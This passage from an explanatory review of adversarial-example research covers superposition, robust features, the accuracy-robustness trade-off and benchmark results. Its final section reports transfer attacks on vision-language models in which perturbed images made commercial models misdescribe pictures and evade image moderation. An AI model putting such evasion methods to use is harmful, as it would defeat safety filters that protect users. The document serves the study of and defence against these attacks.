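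When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different initial weights learned different arrangements, and perturbations transferred 5% of the time. When evidence for each class tended to occur with evidence for one partner class, they transferred 33% of the time. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and perturbations transferred 98% of the time.

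In the 2019 account, perturbations transfer because networks learn the same predictive features. All the networks in the experiment with independent inputs had learned the same seven classes from the same kind of data, yet perturbations rarely transferred between them. In this task, at least, the features also have to overlap in the same way for perturbations to transfer.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

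To test the idea on photographs, the group trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m units just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed each class score up or down. They compared these pushes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original class and the target class. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

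| Dataset | Units in the narrow layer | Ordinary accuracy | Mean overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 66.3% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 66.2% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
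| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 67.9% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.2% | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The highest correlation comes from a network with only 58.7% accuracy, but the correlation also rose as the layer narrowed on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), where accuracy hardly changed. Some of the correlation is built in, because each class score is a dot product with that class's direction. An attack that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" therefore has to change the other scores according to how much their directions overlap with that movement. In a two-dimensional layer, an attack can do little else. The correlations show how interference shapes the side effects of an attack, but not that the attack would have failed without interference.

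The CIFAR-10 row with ten units makes it hard to claim that overlapping class directions are the main cause. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have ten classes and usually far more than ten dimensions before the output, yet small perturbations still reduce their accuracy to almost zero. If superposition is responsible, the relevant overlaps must mostly be between features in earlier layers. The group notes that testing this would first require a way to find those features.

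Stevinson and colleagues showed that a narrow layer need not be part of the design. Without one, increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard regularisation may therefore make networks vulnerable. But the correlation doesn't measure robustness, and in 2014 heavier weight decay made linear MNIST classifiers harder to fool.

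### Does robust training drop features or clean them?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the overlaps to the 2019 distinction between robust and non-robust features. Elimadi used the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 units, and made 30 of the features strong, with values up to 6.0, and 70 weak, with values up to only 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, a network with standard training kept all 100.

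Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. This is plausible, but the toy data make that outcome almost inevitable. The attack could change each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. That is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can have, and no network could reliably rebuild such features under attack. The features also have no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here only means weak.

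If Elimadi is right, Gorton and Lewis's finding that adversarial training reduces superposition is poor evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. Adversarial training would make the network more robust by removing fragile features, and superposition would fall as a by-product.

An earlier theory, Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020), describes a different change. It models each image as a few patterns from a long list, plus noise. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that when a two-layer ReLU network learns from such images with standard training, its units mostly line up with single patterns but also pick up tiny amounts of many others, which they call dense mixtures. An ordinary image contains few of the patterns, so the mixture hardly affects the unit, but a perturbation can align with the whole mixture and change the unit's output a lot. Adversarial training removes most of the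 mixture and leaves the main pattern, which the title calls purification.

The mechanism resembles interference, since many tiny responses add up only under attack. But in the setting of Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, the patterns are at right angles and the network has enough room for all of them. The mixtures build up because of how gradient descent works, so a larger layer would not necessarily prevent them. In Elimadi's toy networks, adversarial training deletes useful but fragile patterns, whereas purification keeps a useful pattern and removes the mixtures from the unit that detects it. Both could happen in the same network.

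### Rival explanations, or one mechanism?

By the 2019 definition, these accounts don't conflict with the feature account at all. Any function of the image counts as a feature, so the reading of an overlapping "cat" direction can be a useful, non-robust one. Stevinson's group adds that the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label. (Springer's entangled features overlap in a different sense, because they respond to the same part of the picture.)

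Researchers disagree about what a perturbation contains. If it works only through interference from unrelated features, as in the example with the dog and the cat, then the "cat" reading is a mixture like Goh's second construction. The fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as the whole explanation.

Gorton and Lewis reply that adversarial perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This would explain the fixed-target result if the features that overlap with "cat" also help to predict cats. Stevinson's image classifiers provide some support. Classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", had overlapping directions, and the pattern of overlaps was similar in networks with different initial weights.

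Superposition may be better at explaining the perturbations that Nakkiran designed, which fool one network but give other networks nothing useful to learn in training. If a layer can arrange its features in many equally good ways, the overlaps will depend partly on the initial weights. An attack on those overlaps should then fail on other networks, as it did 95% of the time in the task with independent inputs. Overlaps produced by similar classes would account for the perturbations that do transfer. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by checking whether Nakkiran's perturbations change more unrelated features than ordinary perturbations do.

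### The challenge from single units

Superposition was also meant to explain why many units in a network respond to seemingly unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network. Cammarata had helped find the example that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog units. Researchers assumed that later units recovered the car from this combination, but when Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later unit uses it.

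Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design for overloading its later layers. Researchers could interpret almost no units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata traced the response of the unit that responds to cats and cars to a V shape they share.

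Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Critics quoted in the same news report include Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch. Cammarata also accepts that judgements about what counts as one job for a unit are partly subjective.

The other recent evidence comes from neurons in the MLP layers of language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons is as sparse as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

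In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts ("experts") of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, and short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would respond to a passage. The study also includes random-direction baselines, which are essential because a high share of interpretable neurons would not make neurons special if random mixtures of them were just as interpretable.

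In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the sparsity test on 23 language models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply challenges the claim of sparsity but defers testing the estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job.

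### Can clean units and overlapping features coexist?

Even if nearly every unit responds to only one feature, features may still overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes features that overlap (superposition) from units that respond to several features (polysemanticity). A layer with two units could store two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere because their directions are at right angles. Conversely, every unit in a wide layer could respond to a single feature while a narrower layer that receives their output stores those features in overlapping directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something similar in transformers. Features would be compressed in the residual stream, the shared list of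 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons.

The studies of language models also used ordinary text, whereas an attacker looks for the rare inputs on which many small effects add up. Superposition works because unrelated features are seldom active together on ordinary inputs, so we would expect a rate of 1% for two unrelated concepts with or without it. Switching off the weakest activations does little harm on ordinary text, but Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures consist of weak responses.

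Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions an assumption behind all calculations of interference between features, that a network represents features as directions it can scale and add. In language models, he found a single direction that steered the output towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of directions that each steered the output towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards a third, unrelated task. If image classifiers behave the same way, adding up overlaps will give the wrong answer for large changes, though it could still be a good approximation for very small ones.

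For adversarial examples, the most relevant of these results is Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1, because it is an image classifier. If tangled units made the original vulnerable, the redesigned network should take clearly larger perturbations to fool, and SuperDeepFool could measure the difference in an afternoon. If the two networks were equally fragile, the tangling that people saw in the units would have little to do with the vulnerability.

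The 2014 claim that single units are no more meaningful than random directions looks doubtful for the redesigned network, where nearly every unit in the last layer has an obvious meaning. It may have been closer to the truth for AlexNet, which is older than InceptionV1. The studies by Arora, Tigges, and Shone and Dunlap can't settle the question for either network because they cover only language models. Shalizi's objection to the 2014 captions also applies to the new ones, because people find themes easily. A fair test would show people the top images for single units and for random directions, without telling them which is which, and compare how well their descriptions predict each unit's or direction's response to new images.

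## What does a classifier lose when it is trained to ignore non-robust features?

If non-robust features help predict the class, a network that ignores them should make more mistakes on ordinary images. Adversarial training offers a test because it discourages a network from using these features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity perturbations of several sizes, then attacked each network with perturbations of the size used to train it.

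| Perturbation limit | Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

With standard training, ordinary accuracy was 92.20%. The loss of ordinary accuracy grew with the perturbation limit, as we would expect if a stronger attacker makes more features unusable. When the group mixed unperturbed images into training at 8/255, ordinary accuracy recovered to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. These results fit the prediction, but a training method that works badly could also produce them.

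### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues also described an artificial problem in which no training method can avoid the loss. The label y is −1 or +1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d other features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. To get the highest ordinary accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features.

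Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to turn x₁ from 1 into −1, but it moves the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, where they look exactly like those of the other class. The group proved that if a classifier's error on ordinary inputs is at most δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 0.01 × 19 = 19% of attacked ones.

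This is because 95% of attacked inputs have a correct x₁ and misleading weak features, which makes them look the same as ordinary inputs from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. Those inputs make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all attacked inputs, right. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong class, and a classifier could get those right only by giving up much more ordinary accuracy.

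At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95% it reaches 95%, which a classifier achieves by using x₁ alone. More training data would not help, because the conflict is part of the classification problem. But the bound depends on x₁ sometimes being wrong. If robust features could identify the class of every photograph, a classifier would not have to give up accuracy to become robust.

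A test with real digits supports the mechanism. The group used standard training to teach linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. A classifier that used few pixels was more robust than one trained adversarially on the whole image. Adding pixels with weaker correlations made the classifier more accurate but less robust.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

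Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real images. They found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance, or 54 steps of 1/255, while attacks are usually limited to 8 steps. In Restricted ImageNet the distance was 0.180, compared with a perturbation limit of 0.005, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

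If every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Moving a horse picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the original and more than r from every image in another class, so the label stays the same. Building this classifier would require every possible image of each class, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train it.

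The argument answers Tsipras's example, because the classes there overlap and the attacker can shift each class's average features to those of the other class. However, a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. If we drew 60,000 inputs from the example with 10,000 weak features, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's limit. The sample would pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured images and not the underlying distribution, and they expect images close to another class to be rare. Their measurements show that the benchmark images don't rule out a robust classifier, but they don't show that one could work on new photographs.

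### Too little data, or the wrong training method?

The same group's experiments suggest a more ordinary reason for the loss, which is that robust training generalised poorly to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of perturbed training images but only 43.5% of perturbed test images. On unperturbed images, it scored 99.8% on the training set and 83.5% on the test set. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly.

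Dropout reduced this gap. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed copy. In one setting, adding dropout to TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and also raised ordinary accuracy slightly. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved ordinary accuracy but not robust accuracy.

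Other researchers have constructed problems where a robust classifier exists but takes many more examples to learn, or far more computation to find. Tsipras's group points out that unlimited data would remove the trade-off in the first kind of problem but not in their own. When they varied the number of training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy with very few images, especially on MNIST, but standard training overtook it with more. This is evidence against a simple shortage of data as the cause of the trade-off, although the full datasets may still have been too small for robust training to catch up.

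The best way to separate these explanations would be to train matched pairs of networks, one with standard and one with adversarial training, on larger and larger sets of the same images. The gap in ordinary accuracy should shrink towards zero if the cause is too little data, and level off above zero if robust features cannot identify every image. If a new training method closed the gap without extra data, that would suggest that the existing training method causes it. Repeating the comparison at several perturbation limits would also help, since a trade-off at 8/255 may not exist at 2/255.

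### Why standard training prefers the fragile features

Even if robust features are sufficient, standard training may not learn them. Li and Li analyse simplified images made of patches in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). A few patches contain a strong robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ears. Many others contain a weak non-robust feature, such as a faint texture. Every patch also contains noise.

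In one of their simulations, an image has 16 patches. One contains the robust feature with a strength of 2, and the other fifteen contain the non-robust feature with a strength of 1. The attacker's limit is 1.2, so an attack can replace the non-robust feature with another class's but can only weaken the robust one.

The network has two layers, and its units respond very weakly to small inputs. Early in training, the growth of a unit's response to a feature depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches. This sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one. The response to the non-robust feature therefore grows faster, and the gap widens because larger responses also grow faster. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, little gradient remains for learning the robust feature, much as Springer's group had speculated.

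Adversarial training starts the same way. But once the network starts to rely on the non-robust feature, the attack begins to erase it, so learning more of it no longer lowers the loss. The network keeps learning the robust feature, which survives the attack. In the simulation, this change came at around epoch 150. Until then, the network had perfect ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

Li and Li prove that, for images with enough dimensions, standard training gives almost perfect accuracy on unperturbed images but almost no robustness, while adversarial training gives almost perfect accuracy even under attack. The proof for standard training uses a perturbation that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the perturbation would transfer to any network that had learned the same features.

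In this model, a robust classifier loses no accuracy, because the robust feature is present in every image and always indicates the correct class. The theory can explain why a network ignores good robust features, but not why robust networks are less accurate on real photographs. The result also depends on how common the features are. With two robust patches instead of one, the sums would be 16 and 14, and the robust feature would grow slightly faster.

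The pair also tracked what real networks learned from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used a method similar to that of Ilyas's group to build test images from the activations of a robust or a standard network. Standard training mostly improved accuracy on the images built from a standard network, while adversarial training shifted learning towards those built from a robust one. This agrees with the theory, but Crawford's group later found that images built from a robust network still contain non-robust features.

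### The best scores so far

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with networks trained in the standard way. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026. The last column shows the average loss of ordinary accuracy among robust networks for which he found a standard network with exactly the same architecture.

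| Images and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best standard network | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

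The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. The losses also don't isolate the effect of robustness, because about a quarter of the robust networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used extra training data, which their standard counterparts may not have had.

All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a post-training step that replaces activations close to their average with that average. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the underlying network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Alone, that network scored 93.68% on ordinary images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so MeanSparse added about 1.6 points of robust accuracy. This gain may overstate the improvement in robustness, because blocking small changes in activations can also make gradients less useful to an attacker.

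Bartoldson's group trained the network on 300 million synthetic images from image generators, 6,000 times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its ordinary accuracy was about 10 points higher than that of the network Yang's group trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and its robust accuracy was about 30 points higher. Reznik and colleagues list four robust ImageNet networks that show a similar pattern. The least robust scored 71.0% on ordinary images and 42.2% under attack, and the most robust scored 79.7% and 62.3%. Better data, larger networks and better training can evidently improve both scores, so much of the early loss was avoidable. Without standard networks trained on the same synthetic images for comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

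Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the loss falls towards E. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting there with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so the exact ceiling is very uncertain.

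### How people do on the same images

To find out what the ceiling might mean, three members of the group looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong. On average they classified about 64% correctly, around 25 points less than on the unperturbed versions. Assuming they would have got all the other images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. That assumption is generous, and three researchers are a very small sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

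The group judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the human testers chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human estimate 96.46%.

These images weaken the separation argument. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54/255 apart, but a change of only 8/255 sometimes turned a picture into one that people put in another class. Such changes may also cause some of the accuracy loss. Early tests by the group indicate that attacks during training can create invalid images too, so a network may be trained to label a picture "horse" when it now looks like a deer.

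### Current multimodal models

Models that accept both pictures and text usually have a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into activations the language model can use. Many open models use CLIP for this. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model, with several encoders. With one encoder, the average caption score fell from 100.3 on ordinary images to 9.6 under l-infinity perturbations of 4/255. With a more robust encoder, it fell from 87.6 to 55.0. Here too, the gain in robustness came with a lower score on ordinary images, by about 13 points.

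*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder fails almost completely under perturbations of 8/255, but still produces fairly good captions with some adversarially fine-tuned encoders. Training the rest of the model on perturbed images can help further, but in *Double Visual Defense* (2025) this worked only when the encoder had already been adversarially trained. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed during training.

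An attacker doesn't need access to the language model. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses only the vision encoder's gradients. Perturbations made on public encoders also transfer to commercial models whose weights are secret, as those computed on several CLIP models did in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In that paper, even a screenshot of a perturbed picture misled reverse image search, and Claude Opus 4.6, shown a portrait beside its perturbed copy, insisted that the pictures showed two different people.

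*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a panda as a dog, or a pizza as elephants. Selected examples don't show how often such attacks work, but in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), the attack made GPT-5.5 describe the attacker's chosen target 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Extra reasoning did not help, probably because the model was reasoning from a false description of the picture. In an image moderation test, the perturbations cut the share of harmful pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

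The vision parts of commercial models were therefore still vulnerable in the autumn of 2026. Attacks on CLIP also work very well on them, which suggests that the models share many of CLIP's fragile features, although these tests did not examine the features directly.

### What robust networks gain

Robust networks have some advantages besides resisting attacks. Adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks, and it can improve ordinary accuracy when training images are scarce. It also makes a network's gradients easier to interpret. Tsipras's group displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels as a picture. The pictures looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones, without any processing beyond scaling and clipping.

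The group also attacked the networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, the l2 limit was 40 instead of 1. The altered pictures from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those from robust networks often looked like members of another class. Blending the original with the altered picture gave a smooth and fairly plausible change from one class to the other. Since the gradients led to meaningful changes, hidden gradients are less likely to explain why these networks resist attacks.

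Tsipras and colleagues argue that the choice of perturbations explains this. Because people ignore small changes to pixels, a network trained to ignore them should depend on features closer to those people use. Their evidence is a set of pictures, and they call their experiments on gradients exploratory. Robust features also don't help with every new task. In LLaVA-1.5, the more robust encoder produced better captions only when the images had been attacked.
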